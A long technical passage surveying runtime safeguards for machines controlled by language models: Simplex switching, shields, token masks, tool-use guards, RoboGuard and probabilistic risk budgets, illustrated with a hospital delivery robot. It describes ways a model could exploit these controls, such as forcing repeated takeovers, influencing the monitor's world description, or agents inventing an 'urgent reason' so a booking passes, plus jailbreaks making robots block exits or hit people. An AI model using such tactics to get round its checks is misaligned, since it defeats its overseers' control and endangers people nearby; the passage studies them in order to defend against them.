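Phan and colleagues designed Neural Simplex to make takeovers rarer. While the baseline is in control, the advanced controller, a neural network, keeps computing commands, but these are not sent to the machine. The system simulates what each command would have done, penalises the network heavily for any that would have taken the machine out of the recoverable region, and retrains it before returning control.

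The rover started from 10,000 random points. The baseline took over in 456 of these runs, which provided about 71,000 retraining updates. The network was then tested without a backup from 1,000 starting points. Retraining reduced the number of runs in which it would have triggered a switch from 100 to 8, and raised the number in which it reached the target from 865 to 970. The retrained network still needs the baseline for cases like those 8.

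The penalty was essential. In a separate experiment, Phan and colleagues trained a network to balance a pendulum, replacing its unrecoverable commands with safe ones and training it on the replacements. On its own, the resulting network issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while networks penalized for such commands issued none. A language model trained behind a backup that corrects it without penalty might also learn to depend on the correction.

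The baseline can protect against tampering as well as mistakes. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) combined Neural Simplex with a new switching test on a simulated microgrid, a small local electricity network. The required safety properties held even when an attacker tampered with the neural controller's inputs. The baseline took over only shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable.

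### Several backups, with regions built at run time

If engineers can prove only a small recoverable region, the module has to switch early. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (October 2026), Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues enlarge the region by using several baseline controllers and considering only the conditions the machine is about to meet. Their delivery robot has to stay within 1 metre of a path. For each baseline and each range of path curvature, they compute in advance the positions and headings from which the baseline can return to the path. This takes about 100 minutes per baseline on a laptop.

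While driving, the module estimates the curvature of the path ahead and keeps only the states that are recoverable for all the curvatures in that stretch. The resulting region is larger than one that has to cover every possible bend. The switching rules are as follows:

- The advanced controller stays in control while at least one baseline could recover from the predicted next state. If none could, the last one that passed this test takes over.
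- During a recovery, the module can switch to a faster baseline once the robot is inside that baseline's region.
- The advanced controller regains control when the robot is close to the path again, in a central region where the baseline is provably stable.

Jäger and colleagues used a slower baseline with a wide region and a faster one with a narrower region. They injected faults into the advanced controller and varied how many steps of 0.05 seconds the module looked ahead. The robot's largest distance from the path, which should not exceed 1 metre, depended heavily on the setting:

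| Setting | 1 step ahead | 10 steps ahead | 15 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with the same equations as the proof | 0.98 m | not tested | not tested |
| Simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise | 3.28 m | 0.89 m | 0.47 m |
| Physical robot | 11.44 m | 1.11 m | 0.68 m |

Looking one step ahead was enough when the robot behaved exactly as the equations predicted, but the physical robot needed 15 steps to stay within the limit in every configuration. That number came from testing, so the formal guarantee does not carry over to the physical robot. In the ideal simulation, using two baselines let the advanced controller stray only slightly farther from the path before a takeover, an average of 0.44 metres compared with 0.41 for the slower baseline alone. On the physical robot, looking 10 steps ahead was enough for either baseline alone but not for the two together.

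In a final test, the advanced controller was a neural network that had learned to drive by copying a person. With 12 steps of look-ahead, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of the path on all three runs, and the backup took over briefly about once per run. There were only three runs, however, and nobody had tested 12 steps under injected faults. The computation was fast enough, taking at most 4.13 of the available 50 milliseconds per decision.

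### What a language model can still do

A language model acting as the advanced controller can choose any behaviour inside the recoverable region. If that region requires only that the robot can stop before it hits anything, the model can drive the robot fast towards a patient's bed and brake at the last moment, park it in the doorway of the resuscitation room, or have it deliver the wrong tray. The baseline controller will not intervene in any of these cases.

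The model can also force repeated switching by accelerating towards an obstacle every time it regains control. The robot never hits the obstacle, but it may make little progress, which can itself cause harm. A stricter test for returning control to the model slows this cycle but doesn't end it. Engineers could leave the baseline in control after, say, three takeovers, but then the model could disable itself for the rest of the trip with three bad commands. Filters that adjust a command instead of replacing the controller avoid some of the abrupt changes that switching causes.

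*ADMITBench* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to language models that advise industrial plants. The model proposes an action, and an independent evaluator accepts it or reports the first check it failed. Separating the model from the final decision does not by itself provide a guarantee, and according to its documentation, the benchmark does not inherit the formal guarantees of a verified switching system.

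Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues describe Simplex as a way to separate capability from authority in their October 2026 research agenda, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. A foundation model (a large general-purpose model, such as a language model) can be as capable as its developers can make it, but it may affect the machine only while the conditions for safe operation hold. They suggest blocking individual actions when a violation is minor, switching to the baseline controller when it is serious, and tightening the limits as uncertainty grows. They also warn that a threshold chosen by testing is not a formal guarantee. This warning applies to the 15 steps that Jäger and colleagues needed.

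Their most important warning is that the decision module's reasoning can be correct and its conclusion still dangerous if a pedestrian is missing from the system's description of its surroundings. Yet in the architecture that Zheng and colleagues propose, foundation models help build that description and the runtime monitor relies on it, so a language model could influence the switching test as well as the commands. On the ward, the distance to the nearest obstacle should therefore come from sensors whose readings the language model cannot change.

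## Restricting which actions the model can take

A Simplex system takes all control away from the language model, even if only one of its commands was dangerous. When the language model chooses from a list of distinct actions, such as walk, trot or stop, engineers can use a *shield* to block only the dangerous ones. The shield is computed from a specification and a model of the machine. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) applied shields to programs that learn by trial and error. Such a shield depends on the rules, a simplified model of the surroundings, and the inputs and outputs it monitors. It doesn't depend on how the learner works internally, so the same construction also works for a language model.

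### A game against the environment

Engineers compute a shield by solving a two-player game. In each turn the controller picks an action, and the environment picks one of the results that the plant model allows. The controller loses if the run ever breaks the rule. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) describes the general method.

A robot drives along a row of floor tiles towards a wall. Its state is the number of free tiles ahead (0 to 9) and its speed (0 to 3 tiles per step), so there are 40 states. At each step the controller keeps the speed or changes it by one, and the robot then moves at the resulting speed. The floor may be wet, so a moving robot may slide one tile farther. The rule is $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{collision}$, or "never hit the wall".

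The computation works backwards from the collisions:

1. Remove every state in which each available action could cause a collision at once. A robot at speed 2 can slow only to speed 1, which may carry it two tiles, so the states with 0 or 1 free tiles go. At speed 3 it may travel three tiles even while slowing down, so the states with 0, 1 or 2 free tiles go.
2. Remove every state in which each action could cause a collision or lead to a state that is already gone. At speed 3 with 4 free tiles, slowing down may use up three of them and leave the robot at speed 2 with one free tile, a state that the first pass removed. Staying at speed 3 is worse. This state therefore goes, as does the one with 3 free tiles.
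3. Repeat until a pass removes nothing, which here happens on the third pass.

The 33 remaining states form the *winning region*, from which the controller can keep the rule forever against any behaviour of the environment. The shield permits exactly the actions that are certain to stay there:

$$\text{Permitted}(s) = \{a : T(s,a) \subseteq W\}$$

where $T(s,a)$ is the set of states that action $a$ could lead to from state $s$, and $W$ is the winning region. For this robot the result fits in a table:

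| Speed chosen for the next step | Farthest the robot may move | Tiles it may then need to stop | Free tiles required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 |

At speed 2 with 4 free tiles, the only permitted action is to slow to speed 1. Staying at speed 2 could leave the robot with one free tile, and at that speed every action would then risk a collision. A filter that checked only for immediate collisions would allow the robot to stay at speed 2, because it would move three tiles at most in this step.

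The winning region resembles the recoverable region of a Simplex system but does not depend on a particular backup controller. It contains every state from which at least one strategy can keep the rule, so no backup controller can have a larger recoverable region for the same plant model.

### Why the shield is both safe and maximally permissive

The shield is safe because the winning region is an invariant set, like the one in the ward robot's proof. Whichever permitted actions the language model chooses, the robot stays in the winning region and always has another permitted action.

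The shield is also as permissive as a safe shield can be. It blocks an action only if that action could take the robot out of the winning region, to a state from which the environment can force a violation, so every other safe shield would have to block it too. The result is a *set-valued policy*, which gives a set of permitted actions in each state instead of a single action.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) defines safety and permissiveness as separate properties of a shield. A shield is safe if it makes every policy safe, and permissive if it allows every policy that was already safe without it. The classical shield has both properties, but the paper proves that having both can be impossible once the specification tolerates some risk.

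The argument does not carry over to liveness properties. Waiting one more step never makes it impossible to reach room 12 eventually, so a maximally permissive menu would always include waiting, and the model could wait forever. With a deadline, the remaining time becomes part of the state, and the menu excludes waiting when time runs short.

Both properties also depend on the plant model. If the model is too cautious, the shield blocks harmless actions. This happens, for example, when engineers assume that the robot may slide two tiles but it only ever slides one.

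The state must contain everything the rules depend on, which can make the game very large. For example, engineers could formalize part of "go gently" by limiting jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, to reduce jolts for a patient. Computing jerk from positions takes four consecutive positions. Cano and colleagues prove that a shield for such a rule must remember at least three, and that three are enough because the possible next position is the fourth. With 100 possible positions, that means storing a million histories instead of the 100 million that the most direct method would store.

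### Masking before the choice or replacing after it

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) distinguishes two ways to apply a shield. A *pre-shield* gives the model a list of the currently permitted actions, called an action mask, before it chooses. A *post-shield* lets the model choose freely, then replaces any action that isn't permitted with a fallback. Engineers decide whether the fallback is a fixed action such as braking, the safest action available, or the permitted action that a learning program rates highest.

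Masking and replacement give the same safety guarantee, but the robot may behave differently. At a junction, a language model might choose to turn left when only turning right and stopping are permitted. With a mask, the model would choose between those two options and could stop. With replacement, the robot takes the fallback action instead, and a badly chosen fallback could send the tray to another ward without breaking any rule. If nobody tells the model about the replacement, it will also base its next plan on a turn that the robot never made.

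Even with a mask, a slow model's choice needs a second check just before the robot acts on it. For example, staying at speed 2 is permitted with 5 free tiles ahead, but would be dangerous one step later, with only 2 or 3 left.

Both methods also need software that converts sensor readings into states of the game. This software should always round towards the more dangerous state, because rounding 4.6 free tiles up to 5, for example, would permit speed 2 too early.

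### A shield for a walking robot

*SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) uses a post-shield to restrict a language model's control of simulated four-legged robots. A person types a command such as "trot slowly and turn left", and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates it into an action. The shield then passes the action on or replaces it.

Each action is a bit-vector, a string of 17 zeros and ones. Eight bits record which feet touch the ground now and next, two select the gait (walk, trot, pace or gallop), four set a speed level from 0 to 15, and three control turning, crouching and jumping. The readings take another 20 bits, which describe the terrain type, slope, distance to obstacles, wind, battery charge and any disturbance. There are 131,072 possible actions and about a million possible readings, so the game is finite and a program can solve it in advance.

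One of the rules limits speed on slippery ground:

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{terrain} = \text{slippery} \rightarrow \text{speed} \le 3)$$

Other rules forbid galloping when the slope is above 8 and jumping when the battery level is below 2. The robot must eventually walk after a disturbance, and it must slow to 5 or less after its speed exceeds 10, so the shield has to keep some record of past events. The specification also includes assumptions about the environment, for example that the slope changes by no more than two levels per step.

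Rodríguez and Sánchez ran 120 scenarios on each of four simulated robots. Each scenario had 1,000 control steps, or 20 seconds of simulated time, with random changes in terrain, slope, obstacles and disturbances. The commands came from a person, from a language model acting as a planner, or from a planner that also received explanations of the shield's corrections. The numbers of rule violations were:

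| Simulated robot | Person's commands, no shield | Planner, no shield | Planner with explanations, no shield | Any of the three, with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor | 84 | 97 | 63 | 0 |
| Research | 102 | 118 | 74 | 0 |
| Heavy-payload | 136 | 151 | 98 | 0 |
| Rough-terrain | 173 | 194 | 121 | 0 |
| Total | 495 | 560 | 356 | 0 |

The theory predicts zero violations with the shield, since the shield enforced the rules that defined a violation and the simulator kept the slope within the assumed limits. These results therefore mainly confirm that the software worked as designed. The results without the shield are more informative about language models. In those, the planner broke more rules than the person's commands did, because it sometimes prioritized finishing the task over staying stable.

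Another test used odd or vague commands, such as "Show us how nervous you are", in 40 scenarios per robot. The translator always produced a valid action, but the robots broke the rules 123 times without the shield and never with it. The shield's average intervention rate was about 7%, and the average speed level fell from 10.95 to 7.08.

If that rate is a share of control steps, the replacements alone can't explain the slowdown. Even if each one took the robot from top speed to a standstill, replacing 7% of commands would lower the average speed by only about one level, but it fell by nearly four. The corrections may have changed later commands too, or the rate may count something else. Rodríguez and Sánchez recorded an average of 26 instability events per robot model without the shield but give no such figure with it, so the test shows that the robots obeyed the rules but not how much steadier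 they were.

The shield took 0.095 of the 20 milliseconds available per step. The reported translation time, 3.58 milliseconds, is surprisingly short for a large language model. Chen and Chandra's model took about 44 times as long per round trip.

Explaining the corrections to the planner reduced repeated unsafe proposals by 59%, from an average of 42 to 17 in episodes of 10,000 steps. The shield still had to stop the rest. All of these tests took place in simulation, where the terrain reading is always right. A physical robot would first have to recognise that the floor is slippery.

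### Masking a language model's own words

A language model writes its output one token at a time, so engineers can also apply a mask to the tokens. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the usual procedure, constrained decoding. Before each token, software checks which tokens in the vocabulary would be a valid continuation of the text so far. It sets the probability of all the others to zero, and the model picks from what remains:

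$$p'_j = \frac{m_j\,p_j}{\sum_k m_k\,p_k}$$

where $p_j$ is the model's original probability for token $j$, and $m_j$ is 1 if the token passes the check and 0 if it fails. On the ward, the mask could ensure that every answer contains an existing room and a permitted speed.

A token mask, like a shield, has to look ahead, or the model could reach a point where it cannot complete a valid plan. *Meta-Ctrl* (2026) applies a method that removes every token with no valid completion. It represents the constraints on a robot's plan as an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the plan from left to right. It handles the spelling of commands separately from constraints on the actions themselves. With this method, an eight-billion-parameter model outperformed much larger ones on a household planning benchmark. The guarantee covers the written plan, but not what might happen while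 a robot carries it out.

A correct format is also weak evidence that the content is sensible. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five small models on 14 tasks. Without masks, 79% to 100% of a model's outputs had the required format, and with masks all of them did. One task was to search the web and then send an email. The smallest model only searched, with or without a mask, because the format accepted a single action. Another model did both and got full marks, although its email body read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

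Larger models make such mistakes less often, but a mask that checks only the format cannot prevent them. If rooms 12 and 21 both exist, the mask accepts either. It also accepts a harmful request in the right format, as *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) warns. Some masks also enforce parts of the meaning, but *AGDecode* (2026) notes that these are much more complex and slower.

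Masks also often reduce correctness on tasks that require reasoning, according to *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026). The paper proposes letting the model write an unconstrained draft first and then produce the formatted answer from it. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that a model can't make a tool call, which is a request to run another program, if the required format has no place for one. A ward robot's model might then be unable to look up a patient's room before choosing a destination.

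*Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) describes a less restrictive approach than a fixed mask for models that produce robot movements. The method changes the model's action probabilities only as much as needed to reach a chosen level of compliance with timing rules.

### Shields for agents that use tools

Many language models act by calling tools, for example to book a flight or order equipment, and the rules for using them are often in a manual written for people. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) turns such a manual into a shield. Language models first translate the manual into temporal rules and constraints on the details of each call. A conventional program then builds a game between the agent and its tools' responses. At every point in the game, the program marks the calls that would make a violation unavoidable and those that bring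 the task closer to completion.

In one example, an agent must check the distance before booking a trip, may not book a flight for trips under 500 kilometres, and needs an urgent reason to book business class. The agent finds that the distance is 700 kilometres and requests a business-class seat without an urgent reason. MENTOR blocks the request and suggests the same flight in economy.

The suggestion matters because agents can get stuck when a guard only blocks actions. AgentSpec, a guard that offers no suggestions, blocked the business-class request in 13 of 20 runs, and five runs ended without a flight. Unshielded agents often invented an urgent reason after the booking tool rejected their request. MENTOR accepts a reason only if it was in the user's original request. Any shield needs a similar precaution, because a model that can write the facts the shield relies on can get forbidden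 actions approved.

MENTOR can also mask tokens, but it checks the finished call again because the mask treats each part of a call separately. On a hospital ward, for example, a medicine and a room might each be permitted, but not that medicine in that room.

MENTOR increased compliance. On a set of banking tasks, the share that a small Llama model completed correctly in all five attempts rose from 0% to 76%. On retail tasks, GPT-5.4 mini improved less, from 21% to 40%. One weakness is that MENTOR's decisions are deterministic once the facts are in the right form, but it needs a language model to convert facts that arrive as free text. In one domain, with the same automaton, an agent completed 80% of tasks correctly in all three attempts when GPT-4.1 labelled the text and 2% when a Llama model did.

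Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *SHIELDAGENT*, give language models a larger part in the decision. GPT-4o extracts rules from policy documents. For each action, the guard plans how to find out whether the relevant conditions hold, gathers the evidence with the help of other models, and runs code that checks each rule. It then combines the rules into a score and allows the action if

$$P(\text{action taken}) - P(\text{action not taken}) \ge \epsilon$$

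where each $P$ is higher when the situation satisfies more of the heavily weighted rules, and $\epsilon$ is a threshold that users can adjust. The weights come from training. Chen and colleagues chose them because some extracted rules are inaccurate, and enforcing every rule strictly would block too many harmless actions. But other rules can then outweigh a violated one, so the guard's approval does not prove that an action complies.

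On the paper's own benchmark, the guard identified 90.1% of the violated rules and had a false positive rate of 4.8%. In live use on six websites, 50.7% to 80.5% of successfully completed tasks complied with the policies, compared with 22.8% to 67.9% without a guard. The guard took more than 30 seconds per case on the benchmark, which is far too long for a robot's control loop.

The two systems' results are not directly comparable because the tasks differ, but MENTOR's mistakes are easier to find. Engineers can inspect its rules once and test the labelling separately, while a guard that reasons anew about each action can make a new mistake each time. When Anand and colleagues tested DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call, it misread the manual and blocked 50 calls in a row. An automaton is better for limits that must always hold, but a guard based on a language model can handle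 situations that a fixed list of labels leaves out, so it is useful for raising alarms or asking a person to confirm.

### When a language model writes the rules

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which uses a language model to write rules and a conventional program to enforce them. The rule-writing model receives general instructions in English, such as "do not physically harm anyone", and a map of the objects and places the robot has found. It reasons about each instruction and writes temporal-logic formulas for the current surroundings. If a person is nearby, it might write $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{goto(person\_1)}$. An automaton then checks the plan from the robot's main language model and rejects it if it breaks any formula.

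The rule-writing model does not see the user's request, which makes it harder to manipulate. In simulation, Ravichandran and colleagues used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, to make the robot block exits or collide with people. RoboGuard reduced the success rate of these attacks from 92.3% to 2.3%. When the attacker could see the internal states of the guard and the map, the rate was 5.2%. On a physical robot, all the jailbreaks tested worked without RoboGuard and none worked with it, and the robot could still do all its harmless tasks.

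As with any rules that a model writes, the formal guarantee covers only whether actions obey the formulas, not whether the formulas prevent harm. In one set of tests, 4.3% of attacks succeeded when the rule-writing model reasoned before it wrote, and 12.8% when it did not. The automaton enforced the formulas equally well in both cases, so the additional failures came from worse formulas.

An incomplete map has a similar effect. In one trial, the user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. At first the map contained no people, so RoboGuard had no rule against approaching one. It added that rule once the robot detected somebody. If the robot had failed to recognise the person, the check would not have flagged the plan.

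Even a formula that looks right can be too weak. In an example of successful reasoning, the model concludes that if the robot goes to a doorway, it must leave immediately, and writes

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{goto(doorway\_1)} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\neg\text{goto(doorway\_1)})$$

This formula only requires the robot to receive some other command eventually. It sets no time limit, and a command that leaves the robot in the doorway would satisfy it. For the resuscitation room on the ward, engineers should write the rule themselves, in terms of the robot's position and with a limit of a few seconds. The language model could still identify other doorways where the same rule should apply.

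## Restricting actions when some risk is unavoidable

A classical shield blocks every action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. If the ward robot's brakes fail once in a million stops, any movement could end in a collision, so the shield would only let the robot stand still. If someone could also trip over a stationary robot, the winning region is empty and the shield permits no actions.

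A *probabilistic shield* aims to keep the probability of a violation below a threshold. It needs a Markov decision process (MDP), a plant model that gives the probability of each result of an action. A program can use the MDP to compute the *minimum achievable risk* in each state, which is the probability of a violation if every later choice is as safe as possible.

### Permitting a limited increase in risk

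An early design, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), compares each action with the safest one available. In one common form, the shield permits action $a$ in state $s$ if

$$Q(s,a) \le k\,V(s)$$

where $V(s)$ is the minimum achievable risk, $Q(s,a)$ is the lowest risk still achievable after choosing $a$, and $k$ is a factor that engineers set. With $k = 1$, only the safest actions pass.

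Suppose the ward robot carries a bowl of soup over two door sills and down a ramp. It can cross each sill slowly, with no risk of a spill, or fast, with a 10% risk. The ramp causes a spill 10% of the time whatever the robot does. The hospital accepts a 20% chance of a spill per trip. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, by Heck, Macák and colleagues, uses an abstract example with the same structure and numbers.

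| First sill | Second sill | Chance of a spill on the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 10% |
| Fast | Slow | 19% |
| Slow | Fast | 19% |
| Fast | Fast | 27.1% |

At each sill, crossing fast raises the minimum achievable risk from 10% to 19%. A shield with a factor of 2 permits both fast crossings, which bring the total risk to 27.1%. A fixed limit at each step can fail in the same way. The shield in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) permits any action that can still meet the threshold when past risk is ignored. With a threshold of 20%, it would permit a fast crossing at both sills.

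The factor also works badly when the minimum achievable risk is zero or high. If the minimum is zero, any multiple of it is zero, so the shield blocks every risky action. If it is 40%, a factor of 2 permits 80%. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a version that requires an action's chance of staying safe to be at least $\lambda$ times the best achievable chance. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the shield permits a 5% risk even where a risk-free action exists, but it can permit another 5% at the next decision.

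In the soup example, the shield can solve this problem by recording the speed of the first crossing. It can then permit a fast second crossing only if the first was slow, which keeps the risk at 19%.

### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Heck and colleagues prove that for any risk threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is a decision process in which no shield, even one with a record of the past, can keep every policy within the threshold without restricting some policy that already met it.

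Their proof uses a process with a threshold of 50%. On the ward, this could be a lift that is equally likely to stop at the upper or the lower floor. On each floor, the robot can choose a clear route or a bumpy one that always spills the soup. A planner that takes the bumpy route only upstairs, or only downstairs, has a 50% chance of a spill, which is acceptable, but one that takes it on both floors always spills the soup.

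Suppose the lift stops upstairs and the planner chooses the bumpy route. If the shield blocks this choice, it interferes with the acceptable planner that is careless only upstairs. If the shield permits the choice, it has to block the bumpy route downstairs, or the planner that is careless everywhere would exceed the threshold. But then the shield interferes with the acceptable planner that is careless only downstairs.

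The threshold applies to all the runs a policy could produce, but the shield observes only one. A classical shield avoids this problem because its threshold is zero, so any possible violation is unacceptable and each run can be judged alone. With a threshold of 50%, whether the bumpy route is acceptable upstairs depends on what the planner would have done downstairs. Asking a language model what it would have done doesn't help unless something ensures that it would act that way.

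### Shields with weaker guarantees

Heck and colleagues describe several shields that each give up part of one guarantee. The *optimistic* shield is calculated as if the policy would have chosen the safest actions on every run that did not happen. It permits a choice while

$$\sum_t p_t\,\big(Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)\big) \le \nu - V(s_0)$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of reaching that point and $\nu$ is the threshold. The right-hand side is the risk to spare at the start, which is 10 percentage points for the soup. A fast first crossing uses 9 points. A fast second one would use another $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$, so the shield blocks it. In the lift example, there are 50 points to spare, and the bumpy route uses $0.5 \times 100 = 50$ on either floor. The shield therefore permits it on both floors, and the soup always spills. An optimistic shield never interferes with an acceptable policy, but it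 can let an unacceptable one through.

The *pessimistic* shield assumes the opposite, that the policy would have chosen the most dangerous actions on all other runs. This keeps every policy within the threshold but blocks many acceptable ones. It blocks the bumpy route on both floors. With the soup, it never permits a fast first crossing, but it permits a fast second crossing after a slow first one.

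A *saturated* shield also keeps every policy within the threshold, but allowing any further policy would break the guarantee. In the lift example, one saturated shield permits the bumpy route only upstairs and another permits it only downstairs. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm for computing one.

They approximate one from experience instead. Their *offline* shield starts by permitting only the safest actions, then goes through a log of past choices and adds each one only if the riskiest policy the shield would then allow still meets the threshold. If the log begins with the bumpy route upstairs, for example, that choice uses up the whole allowance, and the shield will always reject the same choice downstairs. Engineers should therefore put the most useful choices first.

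The *online* shield learns in the same way while the machine is working, but it adds new choices only between runs, because adding them during a run would break the guarantee. If the lift stopped upstairs, the shield could permit the bumpy route there because it had not yet permitted anything risky downstairs. By the same reasoning, it could have permitted the bumpy route downstairs if the lift had stopped there instead.

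### How the shields compare in tests

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on a corridor, two drone deliveries and a power-management problem, all simulated. In the larger delivery task, with about 87,000 states, an agent that ignored safety crashed with a probability of 91.2%. With a threshold of 20%, the results were:

| Shield | Guarantees the threshold? | Probability of a crash | Share of choices permitted |
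|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Yes | 0% | 16.0% |
| Limited factor | No | 0% | 16.0% |
| Limited amount | No | 13.9% | 91.5% |
| Optimistic | No | 58.6% | 96.7% |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 0% | 16.0% |
| Offline | Yes | 20.0% | 74.3% |
| Online | Yes | 19.7% | 73.3% |

A risk-free policy existed, so the "limited factor" shield blocked every risky action. The "limited amount" shield permits any action that adds no more than a fixed amount to the minimum achievable risk. It did best here, but it isn't guaranteed to elsewhere. In the power-management task, with a threshold of 1%, the "limited amount" shield blocked nothing and the probability of failure stayed at 47.9%. The online shield reduced that probability to 1.0% and still permitted 79.0% of choices.

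In the delivery task, the offline and online shields let the agent use almost all of the permitted 20% risk. Engineers should therefore choose a threshold they would accept as the actual risk, because a model that does not avoid risk may well reach it.

The computation was manageable. The online shield handled at least 700 checks per second, and in most tasks 40,000 steps of experience made the offline shield almost as permissive as it would become. The runs were only 50 steps long, and online checks slow down as runs get longer, but with 200 steps a check still averaged less than 4 milliseconds.

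### How small risks add up

A machine that is 99.9% safe at each step may sound reliable, but over 1,000 independent steps its chance of avoiding a violation is only

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 36.8\%$$

The ward robot makes ten decisions a second, so it takes 1,000 steps in 100 seconds. Each step would have to be about 99.999% safe for the robot to have a 99% chance of completing them all safely.

This calculation assumes that each step is 99.9% safe whatever happened before. If 99.9% is only each step's average, the chance of completing all 1,000 steps safely could be anything from zero to 99.9%. It is 99.9% if the same rare condition, such as a flooded corridor, causes a failure at every step, and zero if no two steps ever fail in the same run.

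Compounding also weakens the guarantee from the shield with $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.999$, each decision may reduce the chance of staying safe to 99.9% of the best achievable. After 1,000 decisions, the worst permitted policy may have only 36.8% of the safest policy's chance of staying safe.

### From per-step thresholds to a risk budget

One remedy is to choose per-step thresholds that add up to the acceptable total risk. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) use a shield that permits an action only if the risk of taking it and then following a backup policy is below that step's threshold. Dividing a total of 1% equally among 1,000 steps allows each step a risk of one in 100,000, and they note that an equal division is typically too conservative. When there is no fixed end, they suggest thresholds that shrink over time. The first step gets about 61% of the total and the tenth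 only 0.6%, so the model soon loses most of its freedom.

The sum of the thresholds limits the overall risk when the backup policy is free of risk. Otherwise, engineers have to subtract the unavoidable risk from the total before setting the thresholds. Suppose they want to keep the overall risk within 20% and give each of two steps a threshold of 10%. At the first step, every action carries a 15% risk, so the backup policy takes over. At the second, the shield permits an action with a 9% risk because it is below the threshold. The overall risk is $0.15 + 0.85 \times 0.09$, or about 22.7%. To stay within 20%, the thresholds should add up to no more than 5%.

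A running *risk budget* depends on what has already happened. After each step, the shield subtracts the risk just taken and adjusts for the fact that the machine survived:

$$B' = \frac{B - r}{1 - r}$$

where $B$ is the old budget, $r$ is the chance of a violation during that step, and $B'$ is the new budget. The next action is permitted if its lowest achievable risk, including all later steps, is within $B'$.

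With the soup, the budget starts at 20%. A fast first crossing reduces it to $(0.2 - 0.1)/0.9$, or 11.1%. A fast second crossing would then bring the remaining risk to 19%, so the shield blocks it. The shield permits a slow second crossing, which leaves only the ramp's 10%. If the first crossing is slow, the budget is still 20% and the second can be fast. A fixed threshold of 20% at each step would permit both fast crossings.

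Goodall and Belardinelli warn against subtracting an action's whole future risk from the budget, because this would count the same risk repeatedly. After a slow first crossing, it would subtract the ramp's risk in advance and reduce the budget to 10%. The shield would then block a fast second crossing, even though the trip's total risk would be only 19%.

A simple running budget can still allow too much risk when an action has random outcomes. Suppose the budget is 20%, and the lift is equally likely to stop at a floor with an unavoidable 30% risk or at one with no unavoidable risk. The average is 15%, so the robot may enter the lift. If it may then take a 20% risk on the floor with no unavoidable risk, the overall risk can reach 25%, above the 20% budget.

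*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) solves this by making the agent assign a risk budget to each possible next state before it knows which one it will reach. The probability-weighted average of these budgets may not exceed the current budget, and no state may get less than its minimum achievable risk. In this example, the agent could assign 30% to the risky floor and at most 10% to the other.

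They prove that any policy learned within this shield meets the threshold. If the minimum risks are exact, the best acceptable policy also remains available. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the agent must make commitments about situations that may never occur. In the bumpy-route example, it could assign 100% to the upper floor and 0% to the lower one, or the reverse, but not 100% to both.

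The extra decisions make learning harder. Goodall and Belardinelli found that agents with their simpler shield scored higher on all four tasks compared, for example 26.3 against 19.0 on a navigation task. On another task, the simpler shield's measured safety was 95.1%, slightly below the required 96% but within the reported error. All these agents learned by trial and error. A language model would have to divide the budget sensibly with each action.

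A risk budget also needs a set period. If the hospital allows a 0.1% risk per trip and renews the budget each time, the chance of completing 1,000 trips without a violation, which takes twenty days at fifty trips a day, may again be only 36.8%. Within the period, the model can use the budget for anything, including a fast crossing that saves two seconds on a routine lunch delivery. Engineers can keep a similar running total for lost performance.

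### When the probabilities are estimates

These guarantees depend on the probabilities in the plant model, which engineers often have to estimate. In one of RECREG's modes, the shield learns them from experience. The number of observations it needs for each action in each state grows with the inverse square of the threshold, so a threshold a hundred times smaller needs ten thousand times as many. *ProSh* (2025) maintains a risk budget without a known model, but its rules for updating the budget hold only approximately. The shield in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) normally makes actions that exceed the budget less likely instead of blocking them, because its risk estimates come from learned models.

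*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) applies risk estimates to language-model agents. The software records an agent's past runs, groups the situations into a small number of states, and counts how often one state follows another. From these counts it estimates the chance that the agent will stay safe. In one example, a household agent plans to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The software estimates an 86% chance of staying safe, which is below the 90% threshold, so it adds a warning to the agent's prompt.

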